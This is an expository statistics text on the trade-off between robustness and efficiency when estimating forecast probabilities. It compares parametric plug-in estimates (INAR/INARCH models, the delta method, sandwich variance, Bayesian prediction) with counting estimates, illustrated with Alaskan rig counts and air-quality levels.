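# Robustness versus efficiency in estimating forecast probabilities when the model may be wrong

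## Two ways to estimate the probability of a future event

A probability forecast gives the probability of a future event, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. A forecaster who has a record of the same quantity over time can estimate this probability in two broad ways. One is to assume a mathematical model of how the record arose, fit it to the data and calculate the probability from the fitted model. The other is to find past occasions that resemble the present one and count how often the event followed. The first method gives a more precise estimate from a short record if the model's assumptions hold. If they don't, the estimate can look precise and still be wrong, and a longer record does not remove the error.

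Suppose a company supplies the drilling industry in Alaska, so its sales depend on how many rotary rigs are at work. Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company, began counting active rigs weekly in 1944. According to its *FAQs*, a rig is active only if it drills on at least four days of the week, so a rig being moved to a new site does not count. *Rig Count Overview & Summary Count* (2024) presents the counts as a leading indicator of demand, because working rigs use up what suppliers sell. Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025), in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, study 417 weekly counts from Alaska between 1990 and 1997. The latest count is zero, and the company wants to know the probability that next week's count will also be zero, since another idle week might be a reason to cut production.

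This is a forecast probability, the probability that a future observation falls in a chosen set S, given the observations so far. In symbols it is P(Xₙ₊₁ ∈ S | X₁, …, Xₙ), where X₁ to Xₙ are the counts to date and S contains the outcomes that make up the event. Here S contains only zero. A firm worried about running out of spare parts might choose "two or more rigs" instead.

### The plug-in estimate and the counting estimate

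The plug-in estimate starts from a parametric model, a family of probability distributions that differ only in the values of a fixed, finite number of unknown parameters. A simple model for the rigs has two parameters. The first is the probability that a rig active this week stays active next week, which is the same for every rig and doesn't depend on what the other rigs do. The second is the constant average rate at which new rigs start up at random. The forecaster estimates both parameters from the record, then computes the probability of the event using the estimates in place of the unknown values.

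No rig is active now, so only the rate of new starts matters. The Poisson distribution is the standard choice for counts of independent random events. If the number of new starts follows this distribution with an average of λ per week, the chance of no start in a week is e^(−λ). A fitted average of one start in eight weeks gives e^(−1/8), or about 0.88.

The counting estimate does without λ. The forecaster goes through the record, picks out every earlier week with no active rig, and takes the share of them after which the next count was zero too. If the record holds 100 such weeks and another zero followed 88 of them, the estimate is 0.88. The other three hundred or so weeks play no part. (These figures are for illustration, though on the real Alaskan series the two estimates also come out close together, near 0.88.)

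### How to judge an estimate

The 417 weeks are one sample of many the same process could have produced, and a different stretch of years would have given somewhat different estimates. Statisticians judge a procedure by how it behaves across all these possible samples. Its bias is the difference between its average result and the true probability. Its variance is the average squared distance of its results from their average. Its standard error is the square root of the variance, which measures the spread on the same scale as the estimate.

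The standard error of a share computed from m independent occasions is √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true probability. With p = 0.88 and m = 100, it is about 0.032, so an estimate from a hundred idle weeks will typically be off by about three percentage points.

Efficiency is the precision that a procedure obtains from a given amount of data. The plug-in estimate is efficient if the model is right, because it also uses weeks that begin with two or three active rigs, which carry information about how often new ones start. If this lowers its standard error to 0.02, the counting estimate would need a record about two and a half times as long to match it, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations.

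All of that depends on the model, which is misspecified when no member of the assumed family is the distribution that produced the data. Some misspecification is normal, because a model is usually an approximate representation of reality (Chatfield, 1998, *Prediction Intervals*). How much it matters depends on the error it causes in the probability being estimated. Suppose Alaskan operators always start rigs in pairs, with one pair every sixteen weeks on average. The average is still one new rig every eight weeks, so a Poisson model that matches it still gives a 0.88 chance of a week without a start. But the true chance is now e^(−1/16), or about 0.94. The plug-in estimate therefore has a bias of −0.06, which more data would not remove.

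An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true value as the record grows. In the example with pairs, the counting estimate is consistent but the plug-in estimate is not. Whether or not the model is right, the fitted parameters converge to what statisticians call the best-fitting parameter. Faymonville (2025), in *Model Diagnostics and Inference for Count Time Series*, a doctoral thesis that includes the rig study, points out that under a wrong model this is not a true parameter value, only the closest fit that the assumed family allows. The plug-in estimate converges to the probability that the model assigns to the event at that value. Even when the model is wrong, this probability is sometimes correct. A model may give a badly wrong probability for five active rigs and the right one for zero, so bias depends on the event as well as the model.

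A single number also doesn't show how far off it might be. A confidence interval for a forecast probability is a range meant to contain the true probability of the event in a stated share of repeated samples. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example, the interval for the counting estimate runs from 0.82 to 0.94, a length of about 0.13, and the interval for the plug-in estimate runs from 0.84 to 0.92, a length of about 0.08.

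The shorter interval is better only if it contains the true probability as often as stated. Coverage is how often an interval contains its target over repeated samples, and the nominal level, here 95%, is the stated coverage. Length still matters, because an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true probability but is useless. If the rigs start in pairs, the plug-in interval is on average 0.06 too low, which is three of its standard errors. A nominal 95% interval with that much bias contains the true value in only about 15% of samples. Robustness means keeping the nominal coverage when the assumed model is wrong, so the plug-in interval is not robust.

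### Intervals for a probability and intervals for an outcome

Most forecasts that include an interval instead use a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future observation itself with a stated probability, such as "between zero and one active rigs next week". Some authors call this a "confidence interval" too. Chatfield prefers to keep the terms separate because a confidence interval concerns a fixed but unknown quantity, while a prediction interval concerns a value that is still random at the time of the forecast.

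Let p be the forecast probability. A 95% confidence interval [L, U] satisfies P(L ≤ p ≤ U) = 0.95, where p is fixed and L and U vary from sample to sample. A 95% prediction interval [l, u] satisfies P(l ≤ Xₙ₊₁ ≤ u | X₁, …, Xₙ) = 0.95, where the next observation, Xₙ₊₁, varies. As data accumulate, the confidence interval shrinks towards a single point, but the prediction interval stops shrinking, because next week's count would be uncertain even if we knew every probability exactly.

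For data that take only a few separate values, prediction intervals have a further problem, which Faymonville and colleagues illustrate with air quality. China grades air in six levels, from excellent to severely polluted, and Liu, Zhu and Zhu (2022), in *Modeling normalcy‐dominant ordinal time series*, built a model for daily data of this kind. In the illustration the levels run from 0 (best) to 5 (worst), today's level is 2, and tomorrow's has these probabilities:

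| Level tomorrow | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

No set of levels contains tomorrow's value with a probability of exactly 95%, because the levels left out would need a total probability of 5%. Levels 4 and 5 together have only 2%, and every other level has at least 9%. Levels 0 to 3 therefore have a total of 98%, the next highest total is 91% (every level except 3), and no set falls in between. Better estimation cannot close this gap, because it comes from the process itself and would remain even if the forecaster knew all six probabilities.

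A forecaster who wants a prediction set with a probability of *at least* 95% can still report levels 0 to 3, although their combined probability exceeds 95%. The forecaster can no longer choose the set's exact probability. Another option is to publish all six estimated probabilities, but Faymonville and colleagues object that such a list does not show how uncertain the estimates are.

They propose instead that the user first fix the event, for example level 3 or worse, which has a probability of 0.11 in the table. The forecaster then estimates that probability and gives a confidence interval for it. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so the gaps between the six levels do not restrict its interval, and the user can choose 95% or any other confidence level. The guarantee is asymptotic, so the actual coverage approaches the nominal level as the record grows but may fall below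 it in a short record. The approach also suits many decisions better, because a rig supplier or a health authority usually has a particular event in mind already.

### Model right or wrong, used or ignored

Once the event is fixed, the forecaster has to choose between the two estimates without knowing whether the model is right. Faymonville and colleagues describe the four combinations of either estimate with a right or wrong model.

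| | The data come from the assumed model | The data do not come from the assumed model |
|---|---|---|
| **Plug-in estimate** | Efficient: consistent, with a short interval that keeps its coverage | Biased: a short interval around the wrong value |
| **Counting estimate** | Wasteful: consistent, with a longer interval than necessary | Safe: consistent, with a longer interval that keeps its coverage |

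Faymonville and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between robustness and efficiency. Counting is more robust but can be much less efficient. In their simulations, the counting intervals were more than three times as long as those from a correct model, and shortening an interval by a factor of three takes roughly nine times as many observations.

Counting wastes information, which widens its interval, but the interval narrows as data accumulate. With a wrong model, the plug-in interval also narrows, but around the wrong value, and nothing in the interval reveals the bias. Its coverage falls towards zero as the record grows, so more data can leave the forecaster more misled. This is a good argument for counting when there are many comparable occasions. The argument is weaker when there are only a dozen, because an interval from 0.4 to 0.9 may have the right coverage and still be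 too wide for a supplier to act on.

### What the counting estimate still assumes

The counting estimate relies on assumptions, even though statisticians often call it non-parametric or model-free. Faymonville and colleagues require the data to follow a first-order Markov process, in which the next value depends on the past only through the present value. The probabilities of moving from one value to another must stay constant, and the process must keep returning to each of its values so that comparable occasions accumulate. The effect of its starting point must also fade quickly.

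Counting assumes a stable process, and the Alaskan rig data may not come from one. If oil prices or drilling technology changed during the 1990s, an idle week in 1990 may be a poor guide to an idle week in 1997, and the share of zeros that followed is an average over conditions that no longer hold. A parametric model with constant parameters has the same problem. Wang and Hyndman (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, list invalid coverage under changing conditions among the weaknesses of model-based forecasts, along with sensitivity to misspecification.

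The same caution applies to other methods that don't use a model. Conformal prediction, which builds prediction intervals from the size of past forecast errors, has a reputation for "distribution-free" coverage. Barber and Pananjady (2026) explain in *Predictive inference for time series* that the standard guarantee is for data that are independent draws from one distribution, or at least exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Weekly rig counts are neither, because busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks.

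The forecaster must also know which occasions are comparable. Matching on the latest count alone treats the first idle week after a busy season like the tenth idle week in a row. If drilling is more likely to resume after the first, the counting estimate converges to an average of the two probabilities, which is wrong for both situations. Matching on a longer stretch of the past separates the two situations, but it divides the record into smaller groups. With six air-quality levels, matching on one day gives 6 groups, on two days 36, and on three days 216, at which point a year of daily data leaves fewer than two days per group on average.

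## Estimating the probability from a parametric model

To make a plug-in estimate, the forecaster chooses a family of distributions, fits its parameters to the record, computes the probability of the event from the fitted model, and attaches a standard error.

### Two models for counts

The model of the Alaskan rigs in the previous section belongs to a family that statisticians call INAR(1), for "integer-valued autoregressive model of order one". An ordinary autoregression sets the next value equal to a fraction α of the last one plus random noise. This doesn't work for counts, because half of three rigs is not a number of rigs. INAR(1) replaces the multiplication with binomial thinning, written α∘x. Each of x units survives to the next period with probability α, independently of the others, and α∘x is the number of survivors. The model is then

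Xₜ = α∘Xₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is the number of new arrivals. If arrivals follow a Poisson distribution with average λ, the probability of moving from a count of x to a count of j in one step is

P(Xₜ = j | Xₜ₋₁ = x) = Σₖ C(x, k) α^k (1 − α)^(x−k) · e^(−λ) λ^(j−k) / (j − k)!

Here C(x, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of x, and k runs from 0 to the smaller of x and j. Each term is the probability that exactly k old units survive and j − k new ones arrive. The arrivals need not follow a Poisson distribution, and semiparametric versions of the model leave their distribution unspecified.

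The other standard model is INARCH(1). The last four letters stand for "autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity", which means that the variance of the next value depends on the past. After a count of x, the next count follows a Poisson distribution with mean β + αx, so

P(Xₜ = j | Xₜ₋₁ = x) = e^(−(β+αx)) (β + αx)^j / j!

INAR(1) and INARCH(1) are more similar than they look. In INAR(1), each existing unit contributes one unit or none to the next count, with an average of α. INARCH(1) is equivalent to letting each existing unit contribute a Poisson number of units, also with an average of α, and adding a Poisson number of new arrivals with average β. This suits cases of an infectious disease, each of which can cause several new ones, better than it suits drilling rigs, since an active rig can only stay active or stop.

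### The same mean, a different probability

Suppose an INAR(1) model has α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the last count was 2, and the event is that the next count will be 1 or 2. The number of survivors is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The next count is 1 if there is no survivor and one arrival, or one survivor and no arrival, which has probability 0.75e^(−1). The same reasoning gives 0.875e^(−1) for a next count of 2. The probability of the event is the sum, 1.625e^(−1), or about 0.598.

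In an INARCH(1) model with β = 1 and α = 0.5, the next count is Poisson with mean 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the probability of the event is 2e^(−2) + 2e^(−2), or about 0.541.

| Next count, after a count of 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INAR(1) | 0.092 | 0.276 | 0.322 | 0.310 | 2 | 1.5 |
| INARCH(1) | 0.135 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.323 | 2 | 2 |

Both models predict a mean of 2. With these parameters, their means are the same after any count x, namely 1 + 0.5x, so a forecaster could not choose between them by checking only the average forecast. Their probabilities for the event still differ by almost six percentage points, because INARCH(1) spreads the next count more widely around the mean. The variances differ by α²x, so this difference in spread grows with the last count. After an idle week there is nothing to thin, and both models reduce to a Poisson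 distribution with mean 1. A supplier can therefore worry less about the choice of model when forecasting after an idle week than after a busy one, although the choice still affects the fitted parameters.

### Fitting the model

The usual way to fit either model is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value under which the observed record is most probable. Write θ for all the unknown parameters together and p_θ for the one-step probabilities of the model. The forecaster maximizes

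ℓ(θ) = Σₜ log p_θ(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁), with t running from 2 to n.

This is a conditional log-likelihood, because it takes the first count as given and uses only the steps that follow.

In simple cases calculus gives the maximum of the likelihood. Suppose the forecaster has a separate record of how many rigs started each week and assumes these numbers are independent Poisson draws. The log-likelihood is the sum of Xₜ log λ − λ, apart from a term without λ, and its slope is zero when λ equals the average number of starts. For INAR(1) a computer has to search for the maximum, because the record shows only the total number of active rigs each week. A total of two in consecutive weeks could mean that nothing changed or that one rig stopped while another started.

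Geyer (2003) gives the standard argument for the method in *5601 Notes*. If the model is right and some technical conditions hold, no other consistent estimator with an approximately normal distribution has a smaller variance in large samples. This is why the plug-in estimate is efficient.

The fitted values then go into the one-step formula. Probabilities of events further ahead come from applying the formula repeatedly and summing over the values the series might take in between. If the fitted average is one start in eight weeks, the probability that the next two weeks are both idle is e^(−1/8) × e^(−1/8), or about 0.78.

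### A standard error by the delta method

Maximum likelihood theory gives standard errors for the parameters, and the delta method converts them into a standard error for the forecast probability. If the probability is a function g(θ) of the parameters, a small error in the estimate θ̂ changes it by roughly the slope of g times that error. With one parameter, the standard error of g(θ̂) is therefore roughly the absolute value of the slope times the standard error of θ̂. With several parameters, the squared standard error is roughly ∇gᵀ Σ ∇g, where ∇g lists the slopes with respect to each parameter and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the estimates.

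A normal sample shows the calculation in one line. Let the data be n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the event be that the next draw falls below c. Its probability is Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The slopes are −φ(z)/σ for μ and −zφ(z)/σ for σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The estimates of μ and σ are uncorrelated, with variances σ²/n and about σ²/(2n), so

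variance of the estimate ≈ (φ(z)²/σ²)(σ²/n) + (z²φ(z)²/σ²)(σ²/(2n)) = φ(z)²(1 + z²/2)/n.

The proportion of draws below c has variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the probability of the event. If c is at the mean, counting needs about 1.6 times as many draws as a correct parametric model for the same precision. If c is two standard deviations below the mean, where the event has a probability of about 2%, it needs about 2.5 times as many. The model's advantage is larger in the tail because few draws fall there, and the model also uses draws from the middle of the distribution to estimate the tail probability.

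In the INAR(1) example, the probability is 0.598, and its slopes are about −0.18 for α and −0.23 for λ. With 100 steps in the record, the standard errors are about 0.07 for α and 0.16 for λ. The data determine the long-run average count λ/(1 − α) more precisely than either parameter, so an estimate of α that is too high usually comes with an estimate of λ that is too low, with a correlation of about −0.7 between the two errors. Their effects on the probability therefore partly cancel. The resulting standard error of the estimated probability is about 0.03, which gives a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.66.

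The INARCH(1) estimate of 0.541 lies just inside that interval. With 400 steps and the same fitted values, the interval would run from 0.57 to 0.63 and exclude 0.541. That would not help rule out the INARCH(1) model, because the interval reflects only the uncertainty in α and λ, assuming the INAR(1) family is right.

The delta method has limits even when the model is right. It approximates a curve with a straight line, so for a probability near 0 or 1 it can produce an interval that goes below 0 or above 1. It also fails where the curve's slope is zero. In INARCH(1), the probability that the next count is 1 or 2 is highest when the predicted mean is √2, about 1.41. There the method gives a standard error of zero, although the probability is still uncertain. The underlying theory is also for large samples. Geyer points out that users cannot tell from the theorem whether the approximation is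 good for their sample, and recommends simulation for anyone in doubt.

### What the fit converges to when the model is wrong

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that under general conditions the estimator still converges to a meaningful limit when the model is wrong. The result builds on work by Berk and by Huber in the 1960s.

The limit is the best-fitting parameter, θ*. Let g(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁) now stand for the true one-step probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model is from them:

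D(θ) = E[log g(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁) − log p_θ(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁)],

where E is the average over the true process. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives the true probabilities. As the record grows, the log-likelihood per observation converges to E[log p_θ(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁)]. The first term of D(θ) doesn't involve θ, so the value that maximizes this average is also the value that minimizes the divergence. Maximum likelihood therefore finds the member of the family closest to the truth in this sense. INAR and INARCH models need a version of this result for conditional likelihoods, and Vuong, in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, derived the large-sample behaviour of such estimators for both correct and incorrect conditional models.

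The divergence is an average over all outcomes and gives no special weight to the event the forecaster cares about. This explains the bias in the earlier example of rigs that start in pairs. The maximum likelihood estimate for a Poisson model is the sample average, so λ* is the true average of 1/8 whatever the distribution of starts. The fit therefore matches the mean but not the probability of a week without a start.

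Some other likelihoods are just as reliable for the mean. *Estimation and Inference for Multiplicative Error Models via Analytical Derivatives* (2026) describes a family of models for positive-valued series, which the user fits by maximizing a gamma likelihood. If the equation for the mean is right, the estimates of its parameters are consistent even when the data do not follow a gamma distribution. This robustness helps in forecasting the average, but it does not extend to the probability of exceeding a threshold, which also depends on the shape of the distribution.

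King and Roberts (2015) make the same point with elections in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*. Suppose a political scientist uses a linear regression to explain the Democratic share of the two-party vote and wrongly assumes that the unexplained variation is equally large in every district. The regression coefficients can still be consistent, but the estimated probability that the Democrat wins (a share above one half) can be seriously biased, because it depends on how widely results vary around the prediction in that district.

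The best-fitting parameter also need not match any number in the true process. If INARCH(1) produced the data in the example above, fitting an INAR(1) model would not generally give α = 0.5 and λ = 1, because other values would reduce the overall divergence. The gap between 0.598 and 0.541 therefore indicates how much the choice of model can matter, but it isn't the exact bias of the wrong fit.

### The sandwich variance

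A wrong model also upsets the standard error. The derivation is short for a single parameter, and Geyer's notes set it out in the following way. Let sₜ(θ) be the score, the derivative of log p_θ(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁) with respect to θ. The scores add up to zero at the fitted value θ̂, since that is where the log-likelihood peaks. A straight-line approximation around θ* gives

0 ≈ Σ sₜ(θ*) + (θ̂ − θ*) Σ sₜ′(θ*),

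and therefore

√n (θ̂ − θ*) ≈ [Σ sₜ(θ*)/√n] / [−Σ sₜ′(θ*)/n].

The numerator is approximately normal with mean zero and some variance V. The denominator converges to J = −E[sₜ′(θ*)], which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. The variance of √n (θ̂ − θ*) is then V/J². With several parameters, V and J are matrices and the variance is

J⁻¹ V J⁻¹.

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance, with V as the filling between two slices of J⁻¹.

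The usual formula, J⁻¹, relies on V and J being equal, which they are if the model is right. The equality follows from the probabilities p_θ summing to 1 for every θ. Differentiating that sum once shows that the score has mean zero, and differentiating it again shows that E[s²] = −E[s′], which is V = J. Each step uses p_θ both to define the score and as the weights in the average. If the data come from some other distribution, the weights change but the score doesn't, so the terms no longer cancel and V and J are no longer equal.

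In the example with pairs, suppose the forecaster has recorded the number of starts in 400 weeks. For a Poisson model the score is X/λ − 1. This gives J = 1/λ* = 8 and a usual variance of 0.125 for √n (λ̂ − λ*). But starts in pairs are more erratic than the Poisson model assumes, and their actual variance is 0.25. The sandwich formula gives this value correctly: V is 0.25/λ*² = 16, and 16/8² = 0.25. The delta method then gives these intervals for the probability of a week without a start, if the fitted average equals λ*:

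| | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.016 | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| Sandwich formula | 0.022 | 0.84 to 0.93 |

The true probability is 0.94, so both intervals miss it. The sandwich formula has corrected the interval's width for the probability that the best-fitting Poisson model assigns to the event, but it has not changed the interval's location. The correction can also shorten the interval, which happens when the data vary less than the model assumes.

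A time series adds a complication. If the model's one-step probabilities are right, each score has mean zero whatever happened before, so scores from different weeks are uncorrelated. Under a wrong model they can be correlated, and V must then include their covariances across time:

V = Σₕ Cov(sₜ, sₜ₊ₕ), with h running over all positive and negative whole numbers as well as zero.

White and Domowitz (1982), in *Misspecified models with dependent observations*, extended the theory to such data. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate V from the covariances at short lags, usually giving less weight to longer lags.

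In the preprint of their study of count series, Faymonville and colleagues give the limiting variance as the inverse of a single matrix, the expected second derivative of the log-likelihood under the true process, even when the model is wrong. With the sign reversed to make the matrix positive, this is J⁻¹, which agrees with White's general formula, J⁻¹VJ⁻¹, only if V equals J. In the example with pairs, J⁻¹ would give 0.125, half the actual variance. The error matters less for their practical advice because the intervals they recommend for a doubtful model come from resampling the data and don't require an estimate of either matrix.

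*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) reports that White's own paper also contains a mistake, in the middle term of the formula, and that White published a corrigendum in 1983. The textbook also notes that when observations come from different distributions, the sandwich estimate is generally conservative, meaning it tends to overstate the variance. Neither point affects the formula for a stable process.

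### When the corrected width is useful

Sandwich standard errors, often called "robust standard errors", are very common in applied work. King and Roberts found them in 66% of the articles with regression analysis that the *American Political Science Review* published between 2009 and 2012. They are useful when the best-fitting parameter is itself the quantity of interest. *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (2012) states explicitly that the intervals are for cases in which that parameter corresponds to a real feature of the population. The average number of starts is such a feature, but a Poisson model's probability of zero starts is one only if the model happens to be right about zero.

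This leaves a narrow range of uses in probability forecasting. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) observes that if a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, so the sandwich adds little. If the model is badly wrong, the forecaster gets a valid interval for something other than the probability of interest. The correction is most valuable when the model misjudges the variability of the data but still gets the probability of the chosen event about right, and the forecaster can rarely be sure that this is so. Short records add to the difficulty because V is itself an estimate, and *A Pivot-Based Improvement to Sandwich-Based Confidence Intervals* (2015) cites doubts about the efficiency of the sandwich in small samples.

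King and Roberts suggest using the two standard errors as a warning instead. If they differ clearly, some part of the model is wrong, and they advise revising the model until the difference disappears. This is sound advice for a forecaster, but agreement between the standard errors doesn't show that the forecast probabilities are right, because a model can have the right variance and still give the wrong probability for a particular count.

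### Bayesian prediction

The plug-in estimate treats the fitted parameters as if they were the true ones. A Bayesian forecaster avoids this by starting with a prior distribution over θ, updating it with the data to get a posterior distribution, and averaging the forecast probability over the posterior:

P(Xₙ₊₁ ∈ S | data) = ∫ p_θ(S | Xₙ) π(θ | data) dθ,

where π(θ | data) is the posterior density and p_θ(S | Xₙ) is the model's probability of the event. This predictive distribution includes the uncertainty about the parameters, which matters in short records. It includes no uncertainty about whether the family is right, because the prior gives no probability to anything outside it.

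Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that under regularity conditions the posterior in large samples is approximately normal and centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. Both converge to θ* as the sample grows. The posterior variance is J⁻¹/n rather than the sandwich variance, so a 95% credible interval (a range with 95% of the posterior probability) may be too short or too long even as an interval for θ*.

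Their example is a normal model with an unknown mean and a standard deviation that the user wrongly fixes at 1. If the true standard deviation is σ, the 95% credible interval for the mean extends 1.96/√n on either side of its centre, when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. The interval contains the true mean in only about 67% of samples when σ = 2, and in almost all samples when σ = 0.5.

In the same model, averaging over parameters does little to improve the forecast. Suppose that the true mean is 0, the true σ is 2, and ten observations average exactly 0. The plug-in probability that the next value falls below 1 is Φ(1), or 0.84. With a flat prior, the Bayesian predictive distribution is normal with variance 1 + 1/10, and the probability is 0.83. The true probability is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. The Bayesian forecast is slightly closer, but the extra variance of 1/n vanishes as the record grows, and both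 forecasts converge to 0.84.

A more flexible family can reduce this error. If the forecaster also puts a prior on the standard deviation, the model contains the true distribution and the predictive probability converges to 0.69. But a prior that excludes the true distribution still leads to the wrong limit, even in a model with infinitely many parameters. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that the posterior in such a model concentrates near the closest available distribution.

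## Estimating the probability by counting past outcomes

The counting estimate avoids the bias of a wrong model, but it can have too little data. It uses only past occasions like the present one, and the event may have followed very few or none of them.

### Independent observations and zero counts

In the simplest case, the n past occasions are independent draws from one distribution. If the event occurred on k of them, the estimate p̂ = k/n of its probability p is unbiased and has variance p(1 − p)/n. The usual 95% interval substitutes p̂ for the unknown p in that variance.

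When k is zero, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, so this interval shrinks to the single point 0, as if the event were impossible. An event with a probability of 1% is absent from 37% of samples of 100 draws, so the nominal 95% interval misses the true value at least that often.

The forecaster can still give an upper bound. The chance of seeing no event in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, and it falls as p rises. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of

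1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred draws without an event therefore leave open any probability up to about 3%, and it takes 3,000 such draws to bring the bound down to 0.1%. The approximation is poor in tiny samples. After four draws without an event, the exact bound is 53%, while 3/n gives 75%.

For small counts above zero, Wilson's interval is safer than the usual one. It contains every p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error computed from p instead of p̂, so it never shrinks to a point.

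### Counting in a Markov chain

If x is the latest value of a time series, the counting estimate is a ratio:

p̂ = (number of times x occurred and the next value was in S) / (number of times x occurred),

where both counts leave out the latest occurrence, whose outcome is still unknown. Faymonville and colleagues rely on a result by Derman from 1956, who showed that for a Markov chain this ratio converges to the true probability and has an approximately normal distribution in large samples.

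The number of matching occasions is random too, so Faymonville and colleagues treat the estimate as a ratio of two averages and apply the delta method. Their variance formula contains infinite sums of covariances across time, which the user has to cut off at some lag. If the series really is a first-order Markov process, however, the sums cancel. To see why, write the error as

p̂ − p = Σ 1{Xₜ = x} (1{Xₜ₊₁ ∈ S} − p) / Σ 1{Xₜ = x},

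where 1{…} equals one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. Each term in the numerator has mean zero whatever happened up to time t, so terms from different times are uncorrelated. If q(x) is the long-run share of time that the series spends at x, the numerator has variance of about n q(x) p(1 − p), and the denominator is about n q(x). The variance of the estimate is therefore about

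p(1 − p) / (n q(x)).

This is the formula for independent draws, with the expected number of matches in place of n. The longer formula is still useful when the next value depends on more than the present one, because outcomes after different visits to x can then be correlated.

Dividing by q(x) can be expensive. The INAR(1) example from the previous section, with α = 0.5 and λ = 1, has a Poisson distribution with mean 2 in the long run. A record of 100 observations contains 99 steps, which divide up as follows:

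| Latest count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of time | 13.5% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| Expected number of matches | 13.4 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 17.9 | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| Standard error if p = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

After a count of 2, the true probability that the next count is 1 or 2 is 0.598. With about 27 matches, the counting estimate has a standard error of 0.095, and a typical 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.78. The plug-in interval from the same record runs from 0.54 to 0.66. The plug-in estimate has about a tenth of the variance because it uses all 99 steps to estimate α and λ.

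On average, a count of 5 has fewer than four past matches. With four matches, the estimate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Even if the event followed all four, the 95% lower bound on its probability would be only 47%. Collecting 27 matches would take about 750 observations, or more than fourteen years of weekly data. Forecasts often matter most in unusual states, which have the fewest past matches to count.

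When the present value has never occurred before, Faymonville and colleagues set the estimate to zero. This keeps the formula defined, but the record contains no information about the probability, so the only justified interval runs from 0 to 1.

### The cost of ignoring a correct model

For a normal distribution, the loss from counting has an exact large-sample formula. Let p again be the probability that a draw falls below a threshold z standard deviations from the mean, and φ the standard normal density. Dividing the plug-in variance from the previous section by the variance of the observed share gives the relative efficiency of counting:

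R = φ(z)²(1 + z²/2) / [p(1 − p)].

Both variances are proportional to 1/n, so counting needs 1/R times as many draws for the same precision.

| Probability of the event | 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative efficiency R | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Draws needed to match 1,000 draws with the model | 1,570 | 1,900 | 3,760 | 15,300 |

R peaks at about 0.66, for events with a probability near 20% or 80%. Counting therefore always needs at least 50% more draws to match the precision of the plug-in estimate, and for rare events it needs many times more. In 1,000 draws, an event with a probability of 0.1% occurs once on average, and the standard error of its observed share is as large as the probability itself. The plug-in estimate's standard error is about a quarter as large.

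Stronger assumptions, if true, further reduce the number of draws the model needs. If the forecaster also knows the standard deviation and has to estimate only the mean, counting needs about 14 times as many draws as the model for an event with a probability of 1%, compared with 3.8 times when the standard deviation is unknown.

Medical researchers face the same choice when they report the share of patients beyond a cut-off, such as babies born weighing under 2,500 grams. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* recommends computing the share from the mean and standard deviation, because sorting patients into two groups discards information. *Prevention of postpartum haemorrhage* discusses a treatment group of 98 women, five of whom (5.1%) lost more than 1,000 mL of blood after giving birth. A lognormal distribution fitted to all 98 measurements gives 3.8%,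 with an interval from 1.7% to 7.8%. The usual formula for the counted share gives a wider interval, from 0.7% to 9.5%.

Three of the five women were close to the cut-off. If their measurements had been slightly lower, the counted share would have dropped to 2%, while the lognormal estimate would have barely changed.

The choice of method can also determine whether a difference is statistically significant. *Improving analysis practice of continuous adverse event outcomes in randomised controlled trials* compares haemoglobin results in a trial of the drug mepolizumab. The shares in the two arms were 6% and 12%, and the difference was not significant in a standard test on the counts (p = 0.37). Fitting normal distributions also gave a difference of six percentage points, but with an interval from 3 to 9 points, which excludes zero.

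That extra precision comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. According to *A distributional approach to obtain adjusted comparisons of proportions*, the method is robust to small deviations from normality. This is reassuring for a share of 5 or 10%, but much less so for 0.1%, where there are few measurements to check the shape against.

### Why no regular estimator beats maximum likelihood

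The statistician Joseph Hodges found an estimator that appears to improve on the plug-in estimate even when the model is right. For n draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1, Hodges' estimator is 0 if the sample average is within n^(−1/4) of 0, and the sample average otherwise.

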